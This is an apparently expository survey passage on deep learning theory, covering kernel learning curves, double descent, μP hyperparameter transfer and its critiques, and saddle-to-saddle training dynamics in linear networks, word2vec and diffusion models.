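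With these eigenvalues and a polynomial decomposition of the target, Karkada and colleagues predicted learning curves on CIFAR-5m (a much larger set of images in the style of CIFAR-10), on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and on ImageNet. The predictions closely matched the measured errors, including the constant factors that theories of this kind usually leave out. They still needed labelled examples to decompose real targets, but never had to compute the kernel between pairs of images. The formula requires three things:

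- The constant c must fall quickly with the degree. Narrow Gaussian kernels violate this.
- For kernels with a kink, such as the NTK of a ReLU network, the data must vary in many directions, so that all inputs have about the same length.
- The data must look roughly Gaussian along each principal direction. Handwritten digits and tabular data do so less than photographs, and the formula works less well on them.

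These are curves for kernel regression, so they apply to a network only if it is lazy.

### Double descent and benign overfitting

In *double descent*, test error falls, rises, and then falls again as a model gets more parameters. The second fall comes once the model has more parameters than it needs to fit the training data exactly. Textbooks used to teach only the first fall and the rise. The learning-curve equations also produce the double-descent shape when the number of training examples grows. One such case has 10 modes of eigenvalue 1, 1,000 modes of eigenvalue 0.00001, a target of power 1 in the large modes, label noise of variance 0.1 and no ridge.

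| Training examples | Factor n/(n − ΣLᵢ²) | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.10 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 16.3 | 1.65 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 0.12 |

With 10 examples, the 10 large modes have nearly all the learnability. Fitting 10 noisy labels with 10 modes requires large coefficients, which give wrong predictions on other inputs. With 20 examples or more, the small modes fit much of the noise. A ridge of 1 removes the peak, lowering the test error at 10 examples from 1.65 to 0.37.

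The last row is a case of *benign overfitting*. The trained function fits all 100 noisy labels exactly, yet its test error is only 0.02 above 0.10, the lowest possible with this much noise. The fitted noise is spread thinly over 1,000 small modes and adds little error on new inputs. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) distinguishes this from *tempered* overfitting, which clearly raises the error, and *catastrophic* overfitting, which happens at the peak of double descent.

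Lavie and colleagues show the more familiar version of double descent by fitting a curve to noisy points with more and more Legendre polynomials, which have one polynomial of each degree. The test error peaks when the number of polynomials equals the number of points. Beyond that, many combinations fit the points exactly, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest coefficients. A Legendre polynomial of degree 10 needs a coefficient about 4.6 times larger than a constant does to have the same average size. Gradient descent therefore fits as much as it can with low degrees and uses the high ones mainly to fit the noise. They had to choose the number of polynomials carefully below the peak, but any large number beyond it worked well.

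Wilson, who also found benign overfitting in much older methods, argues that double descent is not unique to deep networks. Wilson plots it for both an image classifier and a linear model, and traces it to a 1989 paper by Opper and colleagues, thirty years before it became well known. The equations support this view because they also hold for kernels unrelated to neural networks. Wilson does consider deep networks unusual in other ways, such as learning their own features, which a fixed kernel cannot do.

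### Where fixed features need too much data

Chizat and colleagues measured how much lazy training hurts performance on CIFAR-10. They trained widened versions of two standard image classifiers in the usual way, then again with their outputs multiplied by ten million to make training lazy.

| Network | Usual training: test accuracy | Lazy training: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 89.7% | 61.7% |
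| ResNet-18 | 91.0% | 56.7% |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by keeping features fixed. The lazy networks reached only 61.0% and 55.0% accuracy on the training images, because gradient descent is extremely slow in some directions of the linearized problem. Other methods with fixed features reached 82% to 84%, still well below the networks trained normally.

The gap is easier to explain for artificial targets that depend on only a few of many inputs. Suppose there are 100 inputs, each +1 or −1 at random, and the target is the product of four of them, x₁x₂x₃x₄. A kernel that treats all inputs alike gives all 3,921,225 products of four inputs the same eigenvalue. Their learnabilities add up to at most n, so each is at most n/3,921,225, and regression needs millions of examples to learn any of them. In *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023), Abbe, Boix-Adserà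 and Misiakiewicz show that with d inputs, any kernel method needs a number of examples that grows as d to the power of the target's degree.

A network that learns features can do much better if the target builds up in steps. In the "staircase"

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄,

the first term gives gradient descent a strong signal to increase the weights on x₁. Once they have grown, x₁x₂ gives a strong signal for x₂, and so on. The single product x₁x₂x₃x₄ has no such first step. At the start, its signal for each relevant input is only about d^(−3/2), or one part in a thousand for 100 inputs.

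Abbe and colleagues measure this difference with the *leap* of a target. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that any term adds when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. They conjecture that SGD, using each example once, needs about d^(leap − 1) examples or about d, whichever is larger. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Target | Leap | Examples for a kernel | Examples for SGD |
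|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | d⁴ | d³ |
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 2 | d⁴ | d |
| Staircase of four terms | 1 | d⁴ | d |

In one experiment with 100 inputs, a network of 300 neurons learned a target whose longest term multiplies 14 inputs and whose leap is 5. There are about 4 × 10¹⁶ possible products of 14 inputs, so a kernel that treats all inputs alike could not learn this target in practice.

Abbe and colleagues proved the conjecture only for certain targets on Gaussian inputs, using two-layer networks trained one layer at a time. Networks can also have a larger advantage than the leap implies. According to *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025), reusing a batch has an effect like transforming the labels, which can make a hard target easier to learn. *The Generative Leap* (2025) defines a measure that allows for such transformations and is never larger than the earlier one.

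The inputs in these examples vary equally in every direction, which is the worst case for a kernel. In Karkada's formula, a target has a larger eigenvalue if it depends on directions in which the data vary a lot. Kernels can therefore do reasonably well on photographs, where a few directions account for much of the variation.

### Fine-tuning

The fixed-feature picture describes some practical training quite well, especially *fine-tuning*, in which engineers train an already trained model a little further on a new task. Training may be lazier in this case because a pretrained model's outputs may start close to the targets, and the ratio that determines laziness includes that distance.

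Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this on 14 language tasks. They used prompts to turn each task into filling a blank, for example by adding "It was" and a gap to a film review and comparing the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". With prompts, training followed the kernel prediction on many of the tasks. It did not when they attached a new output layer instead. They suggest that if a pretrained model's errors in filling the blank shrink as its width grows, a wide model needs only small changes during fine-tuning. A new output layer with random weights starts with large errors at any width.

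*Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) compared kernel regression with prompt-based fine-tuning on 1 to 1,000 examples and found that their test results had a correlation of 0.97. The gap between the results was also small, which matters because two curves that both rise with more data would correlate strongly anyway.

Engineers can make fine-tuning lazier by penalizing the distance from the pretrained weights. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) did this in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, using LoRA, which trains only small additions to the weight matrices. On a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, a moderate penalty cut the distance the weights moved by 64%, but it cut the difference between the outputs of the real model and its tangent by only 24%. Accuracy stayed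 at about 79.6% with this penalty and fell to 74.6% with one five times stronger.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also tried to predict fine-tuning results from the NTK's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue (with a small constant added to both). They needed only 32 examples to calculate it. When they fine-tuned the same two layers on four tasks, the tasks with higher condition numbers always had higher test losses. The condition number was much less useful for choosing which layers and weight matrices to fine-tune for a given task. On the grammar task, different choices changed the condition number by a factor of five but the accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points.

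Researchers are now applying the fixed-kernel assumption to larger models. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) uses it to study how to save memory by sending corrections back through only some of the tokens, and checks for lazy behaviour on LLaMA-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

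## Setting hyperparameters for a large model from a small one

Kernel formulas describe networks whose features change less during training as the networks get wider. Engineers usually want a network that keeps learning features at any width. Tuning a very large one by trial and error is too expensive, because every trial is a full training run, so they want to tune a small version and use the results to calculate the large network's hyperparameters.

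Copying a small model's hyperparameters unchanged to a large model does not work. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192. The best rate for the narrowest network gave very bad results on the widest. The maximal update parametrization, μP, prevents this shift by adjusting each layer's initial weights and learning rate according to width.

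### Deriving μP from a linear network

Take a linear network with one input x = 1, two layers of n neurons and one output:

hⱼ = uⱼx

zᵢ = wᵢ₁h₁ + wᵢ₂h₂ + … + wᵢₙhₙ

f = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + vₙzₙ

The rule follows from two requirements. First, each h and z should have a size of about 1 at any width. Second, one training step should change each h, each z and the output by an amount that does not shrink or grow with n. A sum of n terms grows as √n if their signs are random and as n if their signs agree.

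- *Input weights.* Each hⱼ has only one term, so uⱼ should start at a size of about 1 and change by about 1.
- *Hidden weights.* The weights should start at a size of about 1/√n, as calculated earlier. A step of gradient descent changes wᵢⱼ by −ηevᵢhⱼ, where e is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. This changes zᵢ by −ηevᵢ(h₁² + … + hₙ²). Squares are all positive, so these changes add up in proportion to n, and each hidden weight may change by only about 1/n.
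- *Output weights.* The change in zᵢ is proportional to vᵢ, and the output layer multiplies it by vᵢ again. These terms also share a sign, so vᵢ must have a size of about 1/n. It should change by about 1/n for the same reason.

At a width of 10,000, a hidden weight starts at about 0.01 and changes by about 0.0001, or 1%. Changes of this size in the weights are enough to change a neuron's output completely.

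For SGD, the learning rate is the desired change divided by the size of the slope. Adam already divides by that size, so its learning rate is the desired change itself. The table shows how each quantity scales with n, leaving out constants.

| Layer | Initial variance, standard | Initial variance, μP | Desired change | Size of slope | SGD learning rate | Adam learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
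| Input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/n | n | 1 |
| Hidden | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n | 1 | 1/n |
| Output | 1/n | 1/n² | 1/n | 1 | 1/n | 1/n |

Biases, the constants that many networks add to each neuron's sum, get the same learning rates as input weights. Transformers also need a change to their attention scores, which determine how much one token draws on another. Each score is a sum of d products, and μP divides this sum by d instead of the usual √d because training makes the products agree in sign.

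Suppose an engineer tunes a network at width 256 and finds that the best Adam learning rate for the hidden layers is 0.004. At width 4,096, which is 16 times as wide, the hidden layers should get 0.004/16 = 0.00025. The learning rate for the input layer stays the same. The variance of the initial weights falls by a factor of 16 in the hidden layers and 256 in the output layer.

With standard settings, no single learning rate suits every layer. If we remove the hidden layer from the example, set n to 10,000 and the slope e to −0.1, and take one step of SGD with η = 1, the change in the output weights raises the output by about 1,000, and the change in the input weights raises it by about 0.1. Dividing the learning rate by 10,000 reduces the output weights' contribution to about 0.1, but the input weights then contribute only about 0.00001. With μP, each layer contributes about 0.1.

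In *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023) extended a derivation of this kind from one step on one example to ordinary training. They had to assume that updates don't cancel the existing weights, that the nonlinearity roughly preserves the size of the signal, and that the batch size stays fixed as the width grows. They also condensed the table into one condition: for both a weight matrix and its update, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector should scale as √(outputs/inputs).

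### Tuning GPT-3 at one-sixteenth of its width

The largest test in *Tensor Programs V* used the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Yang, Hu and colleagues cut its width from 4,096 to 256, which left about 40 million parameters, and ran a random search for good hyperparameters on this small model. The search used 7% as much compute as training the large model once. With the transferred settings, the large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a new run with the original settings. It performed about as well as the published 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model.

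Part of this gain may have other causes. The comparison run used a different form of attention by mistake, and the μP model used 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic because it kept diverging.

A smaller experiment on translation gives a cleaner comparison between transfer and direct tuning. For the same amount of computing, the experimenters could try 5 settings directly on a model with 40 million parameters, or try 64 on a model a quarter as wide and transfer the best ones. They repeated each search 25 times. The median translation score was 35.33 with transfer and 35.00 with direct tuning, but the difference in reliability was more important. A quarter of the direct searches scored 33.62 or less, compared with 35.27 or less with transfer. Copying the settings without μP made training diverge.

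Yang, Hu and colleagues did not expect regularization hyperparameters, such as dropout and weight decay, to transfer, because the right amount of regularization depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the model.

### Depth, batch size and training length

The derivation covers only width. In a Transformer with L blocks, each block adds its output to a running total. Multiplying each output by 1/√L or 1/L can keep that total from growing too large as L increases.

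For example, suppose each of L = 100 blocks contributes the network abx times such a factor, starting from a = b = 1. If training has to raise the total by x, each block has to add 0.01x. With a factor of 1/√L = 0.1, ab only has to rise from 1 to 1.1, so each block is nearly lazy, and it gets lazier as the network gets deeper. With a factor of 1/L = 0.01, ab has to rise from 1 to 2, and this is the same at any depth.

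Greg Yang and colleagues had earlier argued that transfer across depth was not truly possible with any such factor, and that 1/√L worked best in practice. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, found that 1/L does allow it. Their version, *CompleteP*, also adjusts several optimizer settings for depth. In language models of 2 to 128 layers, each trained on 300 million tokens, the best learning rate and initial weight size stayed the same with CompleteP but shifted with plain μP and with 1/√L. In longer runs, with 20 tokens per parameter, the learning rate mattered much less, though CompleteP still had the lowest loss. At 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters, CompleteP needed 11.8% less computation than μP for models of the best shape, and 34.4% less for models with 179 layers.

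Plain μP can fail across depth in image classifiers too. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) reports that a learning rate tuned on CIFAR with a 12-layer network worked well on ImageNet for wider networks of the same depth, but a much deeper one underfitted. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) extends the one-line condition to both width and depth. For one version of the Muon optimizer, the extended condition gives a hidden-layer learning rate that falls as 1/√n, where n is the width. Going from width 256 to 4,096 therefore divides the rate by 4, instead of by 16 as 1/n scaling would.

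The evidence for transfer across batch size and training length is weaker. *Tensor Programs V* reports that the best settings for small Transformers were roughly stable once the batch size was at least 32 and training lasted at least 5,000 steps. That conflicts with the later finding, discussed above, that a language model's best learning rate grew roughly as the square root of the batch size. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that, under μP, the best peak learning rate transferred across widths but not across training lengths. In runs of 5,000 to 20,000 steps, longer training needed a lower peak. The proposed correction is to make the peak inversely proportional to the cube root of the training length, so a run four times as long gets a peak about 37% lower. Engineers therefore need separate rules for batch size and training length.

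### Why a limit is not enough

μP gives a network a well-defined limit at infinite width, and the best learning rate should approach a fixed value as the network widens. This does not tell an engineer whether width 256 is close enough. In fact, useful transfer requires something rather odd. The best learning rate must have nearly settled at the small width, while the loss must still be far from its limit, or there would be no reason to train the large model. Yang, Hu and colleagues pointed this out in 2022 and had no explanation.

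Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, made the requirement precise. Suppose that as the width n grows, the gap between the loss and its limit shrinks as n^(−α), and the gap between the best learning rate and its limit shrinks as n^(−β). Near the best learning rate, a small error raises the loss by an amount proportional to the error's square, so the extra loss from transfer falls as n^(−2β). They proved that transfer makes better use of computing than direct tuning exactly when 2β is larger than α. For example, if quadrupling the width halves the gap in the loss, transfer is better only if it also shrinks the gap in the learning rate by a factor of more than 1.41.

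μP does not guarantee this. Ghosh and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks with μP and Adam on an artificial target that depends on only a few directions of the input. The best learning rate shifted abruptly at a width of 8,192, and the value tuned on narrower networks was clearly wrong for wider ones.

Soufiane Hayou proved in 2025 that in linear networks with μP, the best learning rate converges to a nonzero value as width grows. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) calls this the first formal proof of transfer across width. But Ghosh and colleagues point out that convergence alone does not make transfer efficient. In 2024, Lorenzo Noci and colleagues found that the largest curvatures of the loss settle quickly as networks with μP get wider. Since the largest curvature limits the stable learning rate, this could help explain transfer, but the link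 between these curvatures and the best learning rate is still unclear.

Ghosh and colleagues suggest a different explanation. At each step, they split the update of every weight matrix into the few directions that reduce the loss most and all the rest. In language models trained with μP, the leading directions accounted for most of the reduction in loss and contributed almost the same amount at every width, while the remaining directions contributed more in wider models. If the leading directions determine the best learning rate, it can stop changing at a much smaller width than the loss does. This is a conjecture supported by measurements, and it may depend on the optimizer, since with Muon the reduction in loss was spread over many more directions.

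### The challenge from weight decay

Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, argue that in practice μP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training. Their argument concerns AdamW, which multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ sets the strength of weight decay. Adam's steps enlarge the weights and decay shrinks them, until they balance at a size proportional to √(η/λ). A step of size η then changes the weights by a fraction proportional to

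η / √(η/λ) = √(ηλ).

In the example above, μP divides the hidden learning rate by 16. If λ stays the same, the fractional change per step ends up 4 times smaller in the wide network. This agrees with the derivation, in which weights of size 1/√n change by 1/n. If the engineer also multiplies λ by 16 (known as *independent* weight decay), the fractional change ends up the same at both widths, which contradicts the derivation.

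Several groups had already found that learning rates transfer better with independent weight decay. Kosson and colleagues confirmed this in LLaMA models with up to 1 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, and took measurements to find out why. Early in training, an update changed a layer's output much more than adding random weights of the same size would, and this difference grew with width, as μP assumes. The difference soon disappeared, and after that the same fractional change in the weights had the same effect on the output at every width.

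They attribute the problem to large batches. The squares in the derivation come from the example that produced the update. The other examples in a batch of B each contribute about √n times less, with random signs, so together they contribute about √(B/n) times as much as that example. In the LLaMA runs, B was about a million tokens, which makes this ratio about 23 at a width of 2,048, so the effect μP corrects for is small by comparison. The problem is hidden at the start of training because the examples in a batch then push the weights in similar directions.

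This failure may not occur in every network. Yang, Simon and Bernstein had measured the same kind of alignment in small networks of width 300 on CIFAR-10 and found that it hardly fell as the batch size grew.

According to Kosson and colleagues, μP with independent weight decay acts mainly as extra warmup, because it makes the early steps smaller and the effect then fades. To test this, they replaced μP's learning-rate scaling with a longer warmup. Lengthening the usual linear warmup did not help much. Adding an exponential warmup gave good transfer, though it could require tuning and was somewhat less stable at high learning rates. They still consider μP with independent weight decay a sound method. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) likewise cites research showing that μP helps mostly early in training and that longer runs need adjusted weight decay.

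*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) instead attributes nearly all of μP's advantage over a standard setup to the learning rate of the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers. In the standard setup, the learning rate falls as 1/n in every layer. This setup differs from μP in four ways, and Kalra and Barkeshli tested all 16 combinations on language models of width 128 to 2,048. Keeping the embedding layer's learning rate constant as the width grew made hyperparameters transfer about as well in the standard setup as in μP, and lowering it with width made μP unstable. This fits the table, since the embedding is an input layer and its Adam rate should not depend on n.

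They also found that some stable setups transferred well without any weight decay, while weight decay alone was not enough to make unstable ones transfer well. This counts against the idea that weight decay is essential, but it doesn't settle the dispute. All their setups lowered the hidden learning rate as 1/n and raised λ to compensate, so they did not test the choice between ordinary and independent weight decay. They ran each configuration only once, with models of up to about 1 billion parameters.

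### Was the heavy theory necessary?

In *Quick Paper Review*, LawrenceC objects that a toy model is enough to derive μP, and adds that people could also have found such rules by experiment. The objection has some support because, as LawrenceC notes in a comment, Greg Yang had published a toy derivation himself. *Tensor Programs V* contains both a linear example and a heuristic derivation for general networks.

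A few days later, LawrenceC partly retracted the criticism in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. LawrenceC had remembered μP as one brilliant person's work, but after rereading the literature found that it grew out of two earlier lines of research. One was work by Schoenholz (who had worked with Yang) and others on signals in untrained networks. The other was a theory of wide two-layer networks from around 2018, in which features do change during training.

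The order of events also supports the theorists' case. Yang and Hu derived μP from the infinite-width theory in 2020, and the elementary derivations in *Tensor Programs V* and in a paper by Yang, Simon and Bernstein came later. A short derivation is easier to find once the answer is known. Experiments could also have produced a rule, but Kalra and Barkeshli note that fitted rules for the learning rate require searches that use a lot of compute, and that the rules may fail outside the range of the fit.

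The full proofs add three things to the toy derivation:

- *They deal with dependence.* After one step, the weights and the signals passing through them are no longer independent. For example, multiply a list of ones by the transpose of a random matrix and then by the matrix itself. If the two multiplications were independent, the results would average 0, but they actually average 1. The proofs show that such effects leave the scaling with width unchanged.
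- *They cover Adam and other architectures.* Adam rescales every entry of an update separately, which destroys the simple product vᵢhⱼ. Yang, Simon and Bernstein had to borrow a result from Tensor Programs to show that the scaling survives.
- *They rule out alternatives.* Within a broad family of scalings, every stable one in which the network learns at all is either lazy or learns features, and μP is the only one in which every layer learns as much as it can without blowing up.

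The proofs do not establish how fast the best learning rate converges as the width grows. They also assume a fixed number of training steps while the width goes to infinity, whereas real language models train for many more steps than they have neurons in a layer.

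## Predicting the order in which things are learned

μP keeps a network learning features at any width, but it doesn't give the order in which the network learns them. Experimenters have often seen networks fit simple patterns before complicated ones, and have seen the loss stay flat for a long time and then drop suddenly. A linear network with two layers shows both effects, and theorists can solve its training exactly.

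### Solving the two-layer linear network

Suppose a network with two inputs and two outputs has to learn

y₁ = 2x₁ + x₂

y₂ = x₁ + 2x₂.

If the inputs are *whitened*, meaning uncorrelated and each with a variance of 1, the correlations between inputs and outputs form a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The singular value decomposition splits any such matrix into modes, each of which links a pattern of inputs to a pattern of outputs with some strength s. Unlike the modes of a kernel, these depend on the target as well as the inputs. Here the strong mode has s = 3, because y₁ + y₂ = 3(x₁ + x₂), and the weak one has s = 1, because y₁ − y₂ = x₁ − x₂.

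Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training of such networks under three assumptions:

- The inputs are whitened.
- The starting weights are small and aligned with the modes, so that each mode has its own pair of equal weights, a and b.
- The steps are so small that training follows gradient flow.

Each mode then behaves like the network abx with the desired output sx. Let u = ab be the strength the network has given the mode so far. The loss is ½(s − u)², so a changes at the rate b(s − u) and b at the rate a(s − u). Their product changes at the rate (a² + b²)(s − u). Since a and b stay equal, a² + b² = 2u, and

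du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Starting from u₀, the solution is an S-shaped curve,

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st)),

which reaches half strength at t = ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s). From u₀ = 0.001, the strong mode gets there at t ≈ 1.33 and the weak one at t ≈ 3.45. At a learning rate of 0.01, that is after 133 and 345 steps.

| Time t | Strong mode (s = 3) | Weak mode (s = 1) | Loss |
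|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 4.94 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.007 | 3.99 |
| 1.5 | 2.19 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 |

At t = 2, the network computes roughly 1.5(x₁ + x₂) for both outputs. It has learned that the inputs push both outputs up, but almost nothing about how the outputs differ.

The order comes from multiplying layers together. With a single layer, u changes at the rate s − u, and both modes reach half strength at t ≈ 0.69. With three layers, the rate is 3u^(4/3)(s − u), and the modes reach half strength at t ≈ 3.1 and t ≈ 9.1.

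Saxe and colleagues also trained a linear network from small random weights, without the alignment, and it followed the calculated curves closely. A network with tanh neurons learned the modes in the same order, somewhat later. Tanh is almost a straight line near zero, so a tanh network with small weights starts out nearly linear, which makes the matching order less surprising.

### Sudden drops without a sudden cause

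While u is tiny, the equation is nearly du/dt = 2su, so u grows exponentially. By t = 0.5 the strong mode has grown twentyfold, but the loss has fallen by only about 1%. The loss starts to drop steeply around t = 1 because the same growth has made the mode large enough to affect it noticeably.

Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateaus without slowing the drops. When u₀ = 10⁻⁹, the two modes reach half strength at times of about 3.6 and 10.4, but they still take 0.7 and 2.2 units of time to climb from 10% to 90%.

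On each plateau the weights are close to a *saddle*, a point where all the slopes are zero but the loss still falls in some directions. At the first saddle, all the weights are zero. At the second, the network has learned only the strong mode. Theorists therefore call this pattern *saddle-to-saddle* dynamics. According to Simon and colleagues, small starting weights, greater depth, noisier batches and a penalty on large weights all strengthen the preference for strong modes.

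*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends the account to fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks. It defines a simple solution as one that needs few hidden units, where a unit can be a neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head.

### Two-layer networks with nonlinearities

A nonlinear network has no fixed list of modes to read off in advance. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, follow its neurons instead. Their method, AGF for short, applies to two-layer networks with small starting weights. It divides the neurons into *dormant* ones, which are too small to affect the output, and *active* ones. Training then repeats two steps:

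1. *Dormant neurons compete.* Each has a *utility*, the average product of its output and the error that the active neurons have left. Gradient descent turns the neuron toward the direction of highest utility and lengthens its list of weights at a rate proportional to the utility. A small neuron turns much faster than it grows, so it usually has its final direction long before it matters. The loss stays flat.
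2. *One neuron becomes active.* When the first neuron reaches a length of about 1, the loss drops, and all active neurons adjust together until they can't lower it any further. This changes the remaining error, and with it the utilities of the neurons that are still dormant.

In the linear case, a mode of strength s has a utility of s/2, so the length grows as e^(st). Because the strength u is proportional to the length squared, u grows as e^(2st), which matches the earlier formula.

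Kunin and colleagues proved that AGF matches gradient flow, in the limit of vanishing starting weights, for networks in which each input has its own separate pair of weights. For other networks they relied on experiments. In one, a transformer without nonlinearities learned to do linear regression from examples in its input. Its attention heads learned the main directions of the data one at a time, in order of variance, and AGF closely reproduced how the strength of each direction grew. In another, a network with squared neurons learned addition modulo 20 one frequency at a time, starting with the strongest.

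For these two tasks, the formulas give the order of learning and the size of each drop in loss, but only a lower limit on when each drop happens. Kunin and colleagues had to run AGF numerically to get the full curves. AGF therefore explains the plateaus better than it predicts how long they last.

AGF covers only two-layer networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot) analyzes how deep ReLU networks leave the first saddle during training. Along the best escape direction, the largest singular value of layer ℓ's weight matrix is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other, so at least twice any other in layer 16. The deeper layers therefore initially pass on mainly one pattern, as the linear network does.

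Many loss curves show no visible steps. Kunin and colleagues suggest that a smooth curve may be the sum of many small drops. If so, AGF could still describe those drops.

### Word embeddings

The closest match so far between theory and a practical algorithm is for word2vec, which Google researchers published in 2013. It gives each word a list of numbers, called an embedding, and trains these lists so that words that often appear near each other get similar ones. It became famous for solving analogies by arithmetic. For example, the embedding of "king" minus that of "man" plus that of "woman" is close to that of "queen".

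Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, made two simplifications. They replaced the loss by its approximation for small weights, and they chose how much each pair of words counts so that every pair has the same influence on the fit. Training then amounts to approximating one large table M. If P is how often two words occur together and Q is how often they would do so by chance, their entry in M is

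2(P − Q)/(P + Q).

Two words that occur together three times as often as chance get an entry of 1. Words that never occur together get −2.

The modes are now the eigenvectors of M. A mode with eigenvalue λ grows along the same S-shaped curve as before and appears after a time of about (1/λ) ln(λ/u₀). With very small random weights, the embeddings line up with the modes before any mode has grown noticeably. Karkada and colleagues derived this alignment instead of assuming it, though part of the derivation is not yet rigorous.

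The test of the formula used 2 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, a vocabulary of 10,000 words and embeddings of 200 numbers. The measured curves matched the formula, including its constant factors, even though the experiment used small batches, ordinary step sizes and fairly large starting weights. The prediction was computed entirely from word counts and hyperparameters, with no fitted constants.

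The original word2vec learned in nearly the same way, with some mixing between modes. In both versions, the first three modes corresponded to people's names, government and geography, which are common topics on Wikipedia. The table compares how many analogies each method solved.

| Method | Analogies solved |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% |
| Simplified word2vec, trained | 65.1% |
| Leading modes of M, calculated directly | 66.3% |
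| Best earlier direct calculation | 50.6% |

The third row involves no training. Karkada and colleagues could build M and calculate its modes in about ten minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

An abstract relation, such as the one between "went" and "going", is spread over a handful of the leading modes and mixed with noise from many others. As training adds modes, the relation first becomes clearer and later noisier. Its maximum clarity roughly predicts how well the embeddings solve analogies of that type.

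The clean steps depend on the second simplification. Without it, the modes interfere with one another and nobody has a formula for them. The theory also assumes that a word has the same embedding whether it is the central word or a neighbour, whereas word2vec normally trains two separate sets of embeddings.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step, which it learns to do by training on real images with noise added. It has no labels, so "simple" has to refer to the statistics of the images themselves. The simplest are the averages of single pixels, then the correlations between pairs of pixels, then relations among three or more.

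In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) tested which statistics a network uses as it trains. They made artificial images by drawing random pixel values with the same averages and pairwise correlations as grayscale CIFAR-10 images, but no other structure. They then trained a standard diffusion model on the real images and tested it on both sets. For about the first 1,000 steps, the model removed noise equally well from both sets, so it was using only the averages and pairwise correlations. After that, it did better on the real images. The same thing happened with photographs of faces.

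The theory reduces the network to a single neuron and the data to random noise in d dimensions with two special directions. Along the first, the data vary more than in other directions, which shows up in pairwise correlations. Along the second, the variance is the same as in ordinary directions, but the values cluster around two points, which shows up only in fourth-order correlations.

At the start, the neuron's overlap α with either direction is about 1/√d, or 0.1 for d = 100. The push toward the first direction is proportional to α, and the push toward the second is proportional to α³, which is 0.001. Bardone and colleagues proved that the neuron needs a number of examples roughly proportional to d to find the first direction, but at least d³ to find the second. For d = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, that means about a hundred examples for the first direction and at least a million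 for the second.

The calculation gives the same order as the experiment, but the real network moved beyond pairwise statistics much sooner than the calculation allows. This is probably because the two kinds of structure are related in natural images. If the positions of the data along the two special directions are correlated, learning the first direction helps the neuron find the second, which then also takes about d examples. This resembles the staircase targets of Abbe and colleagues, where each learned term makes the next one easier to learn. Bardone and colleagues don't expect the time scales to match exactly, since their experiments used larger networks and a different optimizer.

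### Where the predicted order fails

#### Large starting weights

The plateaus disappear if the starting weights are large. If each mode in the two-mode example starts at a = 10 and b = 0, its strength u changes at a rate of about 100(s − u), so both modes reach half strength at t ≈ 0.007. Training is lazy, because a hardly changes and b only has to rise to 0.1 or 0.3.

Any order in which a lazy network learns the parts of a target comes from the eigenvalues of its kernel. These eigenvalues don't depend on the target, so the network can learn a simple part before a complex part that is stronger.

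#### Correlated inputs

If the inputs are uncorrelated but have different variances, the solution needs only a small change. For an input with variance v and a target coefficient c, the equation becomes

du/dt = 2u(cv − vu).

Suppose the learned coefficients start at 0.001. For an input with variance 4 and a true coefficient of 1, the learned coefficient reaches half its true value at t ≈ 0.86. For an input with variance 1 and a true coefficient of 1.5, this takes until t ≈ 2.44. The network learns the smaller coefficient first because its input has a larger variance.

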